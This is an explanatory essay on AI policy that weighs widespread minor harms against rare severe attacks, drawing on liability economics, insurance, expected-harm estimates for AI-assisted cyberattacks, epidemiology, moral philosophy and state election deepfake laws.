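# Should AI policy target widespread minor harms or rare severe attacks?

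## Diffuse harms, targeted attacks and the legal tools for each

AI policy consists of the laws and public programmes that governments use to try to limit the harm from artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. In the United States, much of it is recent and comes from the states. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). These bills often have little in common except being called AI bills. Colorado's AI Act deals with bias in automated decisions and California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes involving the most capable models, yet the press describes both as landmark AI laws.

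Some of these laws address diffuse harm, which affects many people slightly and usually has no single identifiable victim or culprit. The standard example is declining trust in election information. Others address targeted attacks, in which an identifiable actor deliberately uses AI to injure a particular person, group or system. These range from a faked nude image of one person to an AI-assisted attack that kills many. Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale specified in frontier model laws, such as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Because legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff, people who work on AI policy disagree about which kind of harm should come first. The answer depends partly on which legal tools work on which harm.

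### How the harms differ

"Widespread and minor" and "rare and severe" each combine several facts about a harm: how badly it hurts each victim, how many victims there are, how often it happens, whether anyone intended it, and whether anyone can name the victim and the culprit. Real cases combine these facts in many different ways. A framework for analysing AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates some of them, covering who or what was harmed, whether anyone intended the harm, and how directly an AI system's behaviour led to it.

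Faked nudes are targeted attacks by any definition, but they are no longer rare. Someone deliberately makes a sexual image of a classmate or colleague, and the result can be devastating for her. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, nearly every US state has passed a law against faked nudes, a step legislatures seldom take for rare events.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. CSET traces the death to a model that struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised her too late. The harm was severe and fell on one identifiable person, but nobody attacked her, so a law against malicious use would not have helped her.

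The same year, journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority had been using a risk model that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments, and thousands fell into debt. The model also counted a second nationality as a sign of risk, so immigrant families fared worst. The harm was widespread and severe for each family, and it was easy to identify who was responsible.

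A deliberate act can also do diffuse harm. Donald Trump's 2024 campaign circulated AI-generated images of Kamala Harris at a communist rally and of Taylor Swift as a Trump supporter. The source was public and the people in the pictures were identifiable, but any damage the images did to voters' grasp of the facts was spread in small amounts across the electorate.

The two categories are still useful, but an argument for acting on "rare severe attacks" may not apply to faked nudes, which are common, or to car crashes, which are not attacks. Comparing the total harm from each category, by multiplying probability by severity, is a separate problem.

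### The legal tools

Lawmakers have six main tools. Each has its own trigger, the fact that brings the legal duty into play.

- A criminal offence punishes a person for a defined act, whether or not the offender could pay damages. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, real or AI-made.
- A civil suit lets an injured person claim money from whoever injured them. Plaintiffs have sued chatbot companies on this basis, alleging that the products contributed to teenagers' suicides.
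- A disclosure duty makes a speaker or company tell people something, for instance through a disclaimer on an AI-made campaign video or a digital watermark in a generated image.
- Notice and removal obliges a platform to take content down within a set time after a valid request. The TAKE IT DOWN Act includes such a duty alongside its criminal offence.
- An ex ante safety duty applies before any harm has happened. It can be as strong as a licence or a mandatory test, or as light as the duty in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to publish a safety framework.
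- Public monitoring means that a government gathers evidence about harms, through incident reports, research or demands for company data. Curl and Rozenshtein point out why this matters for psychological harm from chatbots and social media: the platforms under suspicion often hold the only behavioural data that could settle the question.

In their account, whether to act before or after harm depends on the harm. Prevention is worth more when the damage cannot be undone, as with a death or a decided election. But it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses, and a wrong prediction produces an overbroad rule. Speed also matters, because a viral fake in the last days of a campaign leaves no time for a remedy, while a slow loss of trust leaves plenty. Developers pay first for preventive rules and usually pass the expense on to customers. Under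 after-the-fact remedies, victims bear the loss until a court makes someone else pay.

Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, sorts the legal tools by purpose. Bans aim to prevent a harm altogether, liability compensates individuals, and risk regulation accepts some harm in exchange for a technology's benefits while trying to reduce the total. She sees why regulators chose risk regulation for AI, since many AI harms resemble pollution: they affect whole populations, their causes are hard to trace in litigation, and the people injured have trouble acting together. But she warns that risk regulation deals badly with injuries to dignity, privacy or equality, which are hard to measure or trade off. Her warning fits faked nudes well, because it would be strange to ask a regulator to set an acceptable yearly number of them, and a criminal offence doesn't require one.

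### When rules work better than lawsuits

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, supplied the classic test for choosing between safety regulation and liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions:

- whether the private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
- whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm;
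- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

His companion paper shows how the conditions interact. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends an amount x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

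x + p(x)·h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises something else:

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y).

Here q is the chance that victims sue, and y is the firm's total assets, the most it can lose. The firm therefore takes only as much care as it would for a harm of q·min(h, y), which is less than the actual harm, h, whenever victims might not sue or the firm could not pay in full.

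Liability can give a developer much less incentive to take care than the harm warrants, as two invented examples show. Suppose a software flaw costs ten million people $20 each, or $200 million in all, and there is a 2% chance that anyone sues successfully. The developer will take care as if the harm were $4 million. Now suppose an attack does $500 billion of damage and a successful lawsuit is certain, but the developer has only $50 billion. It will take care as if the harm were $50 billion, and its incentive would not change if the damage doubled to $1 trillion.

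Regulation is also flawed in the model, because the regulator cannot see how risky each firm is and so sets one standard to suit the average. As a result, low-risk firms spend too much on care and the most dangerous firms spend too little. Regulation works better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when firms are much alike. Shavell found that using both works best in the middle range of q and y. The standard can then be laxer than it would be without liability, because fear of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms above it. When q or y is very low, liability adds nothing to regulation.

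### Diffuse harm and the missing lawsuit

For diffuse harm, the problem is q. A voter who has come to distrust everything she reads about an election cannot show which fake caused her distrust, which model made that fake, or how much her loss was worth in money, so the developer's wealth hardly matters.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a general argument about incentives in an article on "algorithmic black swans", his term for unexpected, extreme harms to society from AI. His example is a coding assistant that writes insecure software. The programmers who use it suffer a little, but the users of the finished software suffer most, though they never used the assistant and have little recourse against its developer. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions, where the producer causes harm that falls on other people.

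Kolt gives three reasons why lawsuits do not correct the problem. Users will struggle to hold the AI developer liable for their losses, because the programmers who failed to check the code may be liable themselves. Each user has lost too little to make suing worthwhile, however large the total. And a critical flaw in widely used software could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. The market does not correct the problem either, because programmers often cannot judge how secure the generated code is and so will not pay extra for safer code. Meanwhile, competition rewards the developer who releases first. Kolt concludes that developers bear only a fraction of the cost of the harm they may do, and will underinvest in safety unless governments intervene.

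The argument is persuasive when the victims are outside the transaction, like the software users in his example, but weaker when they are the developer's own customers, who can leave and complain in public. He also treats the chance of a lawsuit as more fixed than it is. The facial recognition company Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from the internet, a small injury to a very large number of people. It still reached a $50 million settlement, because privacy laws in Illinois and several other states let people sue. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume causation when a company had broken certain AI rules, but it later withdrew the proposal. Legislatures can therefore raise the chance of a lawsuit, at least where they can define the injury, which nobody has done well for a loss of trust in elections.

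Administrative cost, like the absence of lawsuits, favors regulation, because hearing ten million claims for $20 would cost far more than the claims are worth. The knowledge condition supports regulation less clearly. A developer knows its own product but not how all such products together affect public trust, and often a regulator doesn't know either. Shavell's regulator knows the average harm. A regulator that doesn't may set a standard that is far too strict or has no effect, so the weakness of lawsuits is no evidence that a particular rule will help. It is, however, a fairly strong argument for public monitoring before, or at least alongside, any rule.

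### Catastrophic harm and the empty purse

After a catastrophic attack, somebody will sue the developer. The developer may argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the deaths, but the victims are identifiable and their losses are large enough to justify a lawsuit.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Weil proposes that when a system causes a smaller harm that its maker can pay for, courts add punitive damages for the much larger harm that the same conduct risked. This would give the firm a financial reason to reduce that risk while it is still solvent. The approach works only if a smaller accident happens first and a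 court recognises it as a warning.

Firms differ in how much harm they can pay for. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) expect mostly small firms to be unable to pay, while Shavell thought that even a large firm can often cause more harm than its assets would cover. Both views have some merit for AI. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so a company of that size can evidently pay for harm near the bottom of the catastrophic range. A start-up that builds on someone else's model probably cannot. Inability to pay is therefore a poor reason to regulate the largest developers against billion-dollar accidents, but a very good reason to regulate them against harms a hundred or a thousand times larger.

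Shavell's other two conditions, knowledge of the risk and administrative cost, do not clearly favour either liability or regulation. The developer knows its unreleased models and test results better than any official does, which favours liability, but a government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon. In an extension of his model, Shavell assumed that the regulator had information about risk that firms lacked, and regulation could then correct firms that underestimated the danger. A regulator needs funding every year, whereas liability uses the courts only after an accident, but so few companies build frontier models that supervising them need not be expensive.

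In smaller targeted attacks, the obvious defendant is the attacker, but damages are often hard to recover from them. A teenager who fakes a nude usually has no money, and an overseas fraudster is unlikely to appear in court. An attacker without assets can still be imprisoned, but only if found. A law requiring platforms to remove the material can apply even when the attacker is never found.

Liability works differently for governments, whether the harm is diffuse or targeted. Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, notes that many governments have immunity from suit and that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. The Dutch benefits affair, which brought down the cabinet in January 2021, supports the second point.

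### What insurance can and cannot cover

Insurance seems to solve the problem of developers that can't pay for the harm they cause, because the insurer's capital is available in addition to their own. Insurers also have a financial reason to inspect what they cover. They can charge careless firms more, make them bear part of each loss, audit them, or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay.

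Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when inspection by insurers reduces risk more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced risks to win business and settled for superficial checks. Trout finds that insurance can do little to improve safety where risks are small or accidents hurt a firm's own customers, because market pressure already works there. It can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, but he does not expect the market to provide that cover unprompted. He suggests legally requiring the major developers to carry insurance, but only for catastrophic risks. The mandate would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would forbid a developer to rely purely on its own insurance company (a "captive"). Trout works for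 an AI insurance company. Although it did not fund the research, his proposal deserves the same scrutiny as any industry's case for making its product compulsory.

Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection to a draft report for California that treated insurance as a way to make companies bear their own costs. A firm that nobody can sue has no liability to insure, so insurance cannot address most diffuse harm, which never leads to a claim and therefore does not affect premiums. This also limits what insurance can add to SB 53. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) observe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the act does not focus on assigning liability for harm and caps financial penalties at $1 million, a thousandth of the damage at which catastrophic harm begins.

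In 2026 insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they seemed to be preparing to exclude these risks. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, the ordinary cover that businesses carry, and most policyholders had not checked their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the US government to help build an AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will keep adopting the technology.

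In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance had not fully covered even the copyright settlement.

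## How to weigh many small harms against a few large ones

A government that knows which legal tools could work on a harm still has to decide where to spend its money and staff. Risk analysts usually start from expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, as in Shavell's model. When several outcomes are possible, they add up the products:

expected harm = p₁·h₁ + p₂·h₂ + …

A widespread minor harm has a probability close to 1, and its total harm, h, is the sum of millions of small losses. A catastrophic attack has a very low probability and a very large h. The formula lets an analyst compare them in one unit, usually dollars or deaths.

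### Harm averted per dollar

Expected harm measures the size of a problem, but few policies remove a whole problem. To choose between policies, a government needs to know how much expected harm each would avert per dollar spent.

Suppose misleading AI-made content costs 50 million people $20 each per year, or $1 billion in all. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm from the attack is also $1 billion a year, so the two problems are equally large.

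The government has $10 million to spend. Labels on AI-made content would cut the loss from minor harms by 2%, averting $20 million of harm. Spending the same sum on safeguards would cut the probability of the attack from 1% to 0.9%, averting $100 million of expected harm. The two problems are equal in expected harm, but the safeguards would avert five times as much of it for the same money.

That ranking depends on the attack's probability, which nobody knows well:

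| Yearly probability of the attack | Harm averted by safeguards | Harm averted by labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $20 million |
| 0.2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.05% | $5 million | $20 million |

If the probability of an attack is below 0.2%, the labels are the better purchase. At 0.05%, the safeguards prevent expected losses worth only half their cost. Even at 1%, the labels would be the better purchase if the safeguards cut the attack's probability by less than a fiftieth, or if the labels cut losses by more than a tenth.

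With the original numbers, both policies avert more harm than they cost, so a government with $20 million should probably pay for both. The example also covers only the first $10 million spent on each. The next $10 million of safeguards might achieve much less, and labels could then be the better choice.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the climate economist Nordhaus (2010) uses asteroid strikes as an extreme case. The expected loss from a strike might be enormous, but the very worst strikes should not influence policy if no policy could prevent them.

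### An estimate for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in the formula with estimates for real crimes. The leading AI companies set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed one. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds and, for deliberate misuse, uses expected harm as the basic measure.

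For each type of cyberattack, the calculation multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Anterola and colleagues started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided that sum among ten types of attack. They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add if it were open to the public. Two of the ten types show how the numbers work:

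| | Phishing and account theft | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 80 million | 60 |
| Extra attempts with AI | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 12% | 0.2% |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $3 billion |
| Added harm per year | $19.2 billion | about $7 million |

Across all ten types of attack, the added harm totaled $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of it came from high-volume crime: phishing, ordinary malware, email fraud against businesses and ransomware against small firms. The four types that require the most skilled attackers added only about $0.25 billion.

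This is weak evidence that common crimes matter more than rare ones. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, fitted them to make the ten types sum to $500 billion, and call the dominance of low-skill crime a modelling choice. They assumed that Mythos Preview would give state-level attackers little help, which becomes less plausible as models improve. Their two estimates of how often an AI-assisted break-in at a large company succeeds, 60% and 8.4%, differ sevenfold. They also left out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

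Most of this crime also harms specific people rather than causing diffuse harm. A phishing victim, for example, knows she was harmed and may have lost thousands of dollars. The estimate compares frequent small attacks with rare large ones and has no bearing on trust in elections.

The paper also estimates that letting only vetted customers use the model would cut the added harm to about $0.3 billion a year. Vetting would remove 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled criminals but only 91% of the exposure to the most skilled, who can pose as legitimate customers. These percentages are guesses too, but the pattern is plausible, so a safeguard adopted to prevent catastrophe might mostly prevent ordinary crime.

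A model would cross the proposed cyber threshold by completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model managed this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Expected harm is the reason to have such a threshold, but the threshold does not use the dollar estimates, so it would stand even if they turned out to be wrong.

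### The prevention paradox

Epidemiologists have long known that many people at low risk can produce more harm than a few at high risk. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, used births of children with Down's syndrome as an example:

| Mother's age | Cases per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% |
| 40 and over | 13 to 35 | about 1% | 13% |

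A programme aimed only at mothers over 40 would miss almost nine in ten cases of Down's syndrome. Geoffrey Rose called targeting the people most at risk a "high-risk strategy" and contrasted it with a "population strategy", which tries to lower everyone's risk a little. Using American heart-disease data, he calculated that lowering blood pressure across the whole population by 10 millimetres of mercury would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

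Most people in such a programme would have stayed healthy for years without it. Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it. Support for population strategies is therefore hard to win, even when they work.

Rose's pattern holds for some diseases and not others. *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, by Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, followed a population for 29 years and found that most future dementia cases arose among people at normal risk. But in a study of British civil servants, smokers accounted for 95% of lung cancer deaths, Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of anti-smoking measures, points out that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when that group produces most of the cases.

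The analogy works fairly well for AI-assisted fraud. A small reduction across tens of millions of attempts could prevent more harm than a large reduction in a rare attack, but few people would notice they had benefited.

The prevention paradox mostly fails for diffuse harm, because Rose was adding up serious cases. The younger mothers had a smaller chance than the older ones of the same serious outcome. A voter who trusts the news slightly less has suffered a small loss, not a small chance of a grave one. The paradox therefore doesn't help decide whether millions of slight losses can equal a catastrophe. Rose also knew how many cases each age group produced, and no comparable data exist for lost trust.

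The risk of catastrophic misuse is concentrated, like that of lung cancer, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a regulator can supervise them all. But those companies have millions of users and cannot tell in advance which of them will attack someone. Rose likewise objected that medical screening predicts poorly who will fall ill. A safeguard that applies to every user is a population strategy against a rare disaster. Many users have an occasional request refused, though almost none of them would have hurt anyone.

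Rose also warned that a mass measure can do more harm than good if it carries even a slight risk. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused only about one death per thousand patients a year. Rose thought it fairly safe to remove a harmful exposure, but wanted anyone adding something new to prove that it is safe. By that standard, anyone who proposes labels on billions of images should have to show that the labels don't mislead people.

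### Whether small harms add up at all

The worked example treats 50 million losses of $20 as bad as an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. Some philosophers reject adding up harms this way, and others have found the method hard to turn into rules about what individuals may do.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg discussed "accumulative harms" such as air pollution. The exhaust of a million cars makes people ill, even though one car's exhaust hurts nobody. This is a problem for the view that the state may punish only harmful acts, because no single driver has committed one. Feinberg answered that lawmakers must decide how much pollution is tolerable, weigh the value of the activities that cause it, and allot shares, so that a driver who exceeds their share does wrong.

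His solution works for exhaust because inspectors can measure it. It works poorly for election fakes, since nobody knows how many an electorate can absorb, and a law rationing political speech would soon be challenged in court.

Another objection is that losses too small to notice don't matter, however many there are. Derek Parfit answered it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a thought experiment. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of every one of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, they inflict agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does in combination with other acts, even if nobody could notice its own effect.

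Parfit's argument is a good reason to count each fake's contribution to a serious result, such as the public refusing to accept a genuine election outcome. But the small effects he describes all fall on the same victims, each of whom ends up in agony, whereas nobody in the worked example ends up more than $20 worse off.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a case in which preventing a large harm to one person would impose small harms on many others. Jones, who works in a television station's transmitter room, is getting painful electric shocks from equipment that has fallen on him. To free him at once, his rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon holds that they should do it, however large the audience. In his theory, people can object to a rule only on their own behalf, so the viewers' complaints cannot be added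 together. Each viewer's complaint about missing some football is far weaker than Jones's complaint about being left in pain.

On this view, a government should protect people from death or sexual humiliation before it protects millions of others from trivial losses, even if the trivial losses add up to more harm in total. This supports laws against faked nudes as much as safeguards against mass killing.

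Alastair Norcross replied to this kind of view in *Comparing Harms* (1997) with a chain of comparisons. One death seems less bad than a very large number of slightly lesser injuries. Each of those injuries seems less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder ones. After enough steps, the chain implies that some vast number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step was wrong, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Norcross also pointed out that societies accept some road deaths in exchange for faster journeys.

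A compromise, which Scanlon himself considered, is to count lesser harms only when they are serious enough to compare with the greater one. Under this rule, many cases of paralysis might outweigh one death, but no number of viewers missing a goal would.

Risk is a harder problem for Scanlon. Jones, in his example, is already in pain, but a future attack has no known victims. If there is a 1% chance that an attack will kill a thousand people in a country of 330 million, each person's chance of dying in it is about one in 33 million. A complaint about a chance that small may be no stronger than a complaint about losing $20. But if people could veto any risk of death, however slight, nobody could build a television tower, because some builders will be hurt. Scanlon's answer was that such projects are acceptable with reasonable precautions. Deciding how much precaution is reasonable requires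 comparing its cost with the harm it prevents.

Scanlon's argument is still a good reason not to put trivial losses ahead of grave ones merely because the trivial losses are numerous. It is a much weaker reason not to prioritize common cybercrime, because a $10,000 loss can ruin a family.

### Heavy tails and irreversible losses

So far we have assumed that an attack would cost $100 billion. Real disasters could be far larger, and the largest can dominate expected harm. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a disaster ten times as costly is always half as likely. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion adds $1 billion to expected harm, a 0.5% chance of losing $1 trillion adds $5 billion, and a 0.25% chance of losing $10 trillion adds $25 billion. The total depends almost entirely on the largest disaster the analyst includes. If a disaster ten times as costly were instead a hundred times less likely,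 each larger disaster would add only a tenth as much as the one before, and the analyst could ignore the most extreme ones.

The tail of a distribution is its range of rare, extreme outcomes. A tail is heavy, or fat, when probabilities fall slowly as outcomes get worse. Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that disasters outside human experience tend to have fat tails. People learn probabilities from experience, which includes few or no extreme events, so even a careful analyst cannot rule such events out.

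Martin Weitzman combined this with the standard economic assumption that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer one is. In the resulting "dismal theorem", the expected loss has no upper limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. To get a finite answer, the analyst must put a price on the survival of civilisation, and the policy advice then depends heavily on that price.

Nordhaus shows in a simplified version when this happens. Let c be what a society has left to consume after a disaster. Suppose that near zero the probability density of c is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Welfare is proportional to −c^(1−α), where α is greater than 1 and measures how much people dislike risk. Expected welfare is the sum, over all values of c, of

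−c^(k+1−α),

and it is finite only if α is less than k + 2. With α at 2.5 and k at 1.5, it is finite. With α at 3.5 and k at 1, the expected loss is infinite. A fat tail is therefore not enough to produce the dismal result, which also requires a strong dislike of risk.

Nordhaus had already argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In the later draft he adds that the theorem treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that believed this would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision, and real societies would not. He also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the tail of the distribution was too thin for the theorem to apply, given how much people normally dislike risk. That evidence is less reassuring about global catastrophes, because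 a collapsing country can usually trade with or get help from countries that are not collapsing, and after a global catastrophe there might be none.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of welfare function in his own climate models.

Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, but Weitzman's warning about where analysts stop counting still holds. The most damaging attack in the estimate by Anterola and colleagues costs $10 billion. Including a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack would raise expected annual harm by $1 billion, four times what they attribute to the most skilled attackers combined. Nordhaus illustrates a practical test with building codes in an earthquake zone. A planner calculates how far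 from the fault people may build, first considering only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then including rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the planner can ignore still rarer earthquakes. An AI regulator could do the same with larger and larger attacks.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible disasters comparable to the worst climate change. In 2008 he felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted this might be little more than raw intuition.

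Irreversible damage, such as a death, is another reason to act early. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is also irreversible, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. Weitzman noted that caution has irreversible costs too, such as huge investments in clean energy that turn out to be partly unnecessary. An AI rule can likewise delay useful products, and the lost time can't be recovered. But repealing a bad rule is much easier than undoing mass death. Irreversibility therefore favours precaution against catastrophic attacks more than against diffuse harms, unless the diffuse harms compound into permanent harm.

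### When nobody knows the probability

Expected harm is useful only if someone can estimate the probabilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say it is "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to check the estimates against. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) similarly argues that some AI technologies create deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability of harm or its size.

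Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates. Casper and colleagues reply that if governments demand strict evidence, they will neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. Diffuse harms are usually hard to measure and catastrophic ones are mostly unprecedented, so a strict standard would discourage action on both. Governments would act mainly on attacks that already have documented victims, such as fraud and faked nudes. Casper and colleagues would start with rules that produce evidence, which is similar to the case for public monitoring.

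A government can sometimes rank the harms without knowing an exact probability. In the worked example, it only needs to know whether the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.2%. If credible estimates run from 0.5% to 5%, the experts' disagreement doesn't change the ranking.

Disagreement among experts matters a great deal when their estimates fall on both sides of 0.2%. Suppose half put the chance at 0.01% and the other half at 1.99%. The average is 1%, so safeguards appear to avert $100 million of harm. But if the first group is right, the government has spent $10 million to avert $1 million of harm. Averaging gives anyone with an alarming estimate a lot of influence, because the highest estimates largely determine the result. This is a reason to fund research that would narrow the range and, while the range remains wide, to favor cheap safeguards over expensive ones.

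The benefit of labels is just as uncertain as the probability of an attack. Nobody has put a credible value on a voter's lost trust, and the 2% effect of labels was invented. Doubts about the probability of an attack are therefore a poor reason to prefer labels.

Anterola and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they turned from cyberattacks to biological weapons. Cybercrime has decades of incident records, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, and any death toll is hypothetical. They divide such an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to escaping detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. AI already helps a great deal with gathering information, but the overall chance of success stays low as long as the laboratory work and the release remain very difficult. AI design tools and automated laboratories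 are lowering those barriers, and nobody has measured how fast. They therefore set no biological threshold and only specify what evidence would be needed to set one.

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the pace of AI progress rather than expected harm, because they see no feasible way to model how faster research would lead to damage. A model would cross the threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's models were improving at about 2.7 times the earlier rate when Mythos Preview came out.

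## Election deepfake laws and why courts block them

State laws against election deepfakes are the clearest attempt so far to legislate against a diffuse AI harm. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio clip, made or altered with AI, that depicts a person doing or saying something they did not. Legislators worry that deepfakes will mislead voters or, over time, leave them unwilling to believe anything about an election. Both harms affect the electorate as a whole, but a court has to apply the law to one flyer or video at a time, and nobody can measure the effect of a single item on the electorate.

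In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment generally protects even false statements. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but they typically require proof of actual harm, as a federal court in Hawaii noted in a ruling excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Few election deepfakes could meet that requirement. Legislators have therefore settled for something easier to prove, such as an intent to injure a candidate or a risk of doing so, but this omits the proof of harm that makes defamation and fraud law acceptable to courts.

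Thirty-one states have enacted election deepfake laws, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland's *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (2026). There are no federal rules on AI in elections, and Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, sees no consensus among the states.

### What a typical law contains

Montana's Senate Bill 25, passed in 2025, has most of the provisions that other states use in their election deepfake laws. Monforton and Schulman (2026) describe it in detail in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, but they represent a political committee that sued to overturn it.

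The law covers AI-generated or synthetic content that shows someone saying or doing something that never happened, or that gives a reasonable person a "fundamentally different" impression from the original. The creator must have intended to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter", but a deepfake can break the law even if it injures no one's reputation and misleads nobody. Distributors are liable whether they knew or only should have known.

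The restriction applies for 60 days before voting starts, although press reports count the 60 days back from the election. During that period, a deepfake is still legal if it carries a disclaimer in the state's wording, which includes the statement that the content "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Satire and parody are exempt, but the law defines neither. News outlets and platforms that publish advertisements are also exempt. The law applies only to people working in "an official election capacity", which it also does not define.

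Candidates and parties may sue for an injunction and up to $10,000 without proving any loss. Candidates can also complain to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who polices campaigns, which can lead to civil penalties or criminal prosecution. Letting candidates sue avoids the problem that no voter could prove a loss. But candidates will act against whatever hurts them, which may not be what misleads voters.

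California let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue. A broad right to sue fits a harm to the whole electorate better than a narrow one, but it also lets any offended viewer take a satirist to court. Michigan's law requires both an intent to harm a candidate and a reasonable likelihood that the deepfake will do so. Texas has one of the narrowest laws, covering only fabricated video of a real person doing something that never happened. Hawaii's restriction ran from early February of an election year until the general election, according to the court opinion on FindLaw.

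| Law | When it applies | Required state of mind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, SB 25 | 60 days before voting | Intent to injure or deceive when making it; negligence is enough when distributing it | Blocked for two plaintiffs |
| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | Knowledge and malice | Struck down; state appealed |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | February to the general election | Recklessness about the risk of harm | Struck down |
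| Minnesota | 90 days before an election | Knowledge, and intent to influence the election | Enforceable during litigation |
| Texas | 30 days before an election | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | On the books; no comparable challenge |

### The Montana flyers

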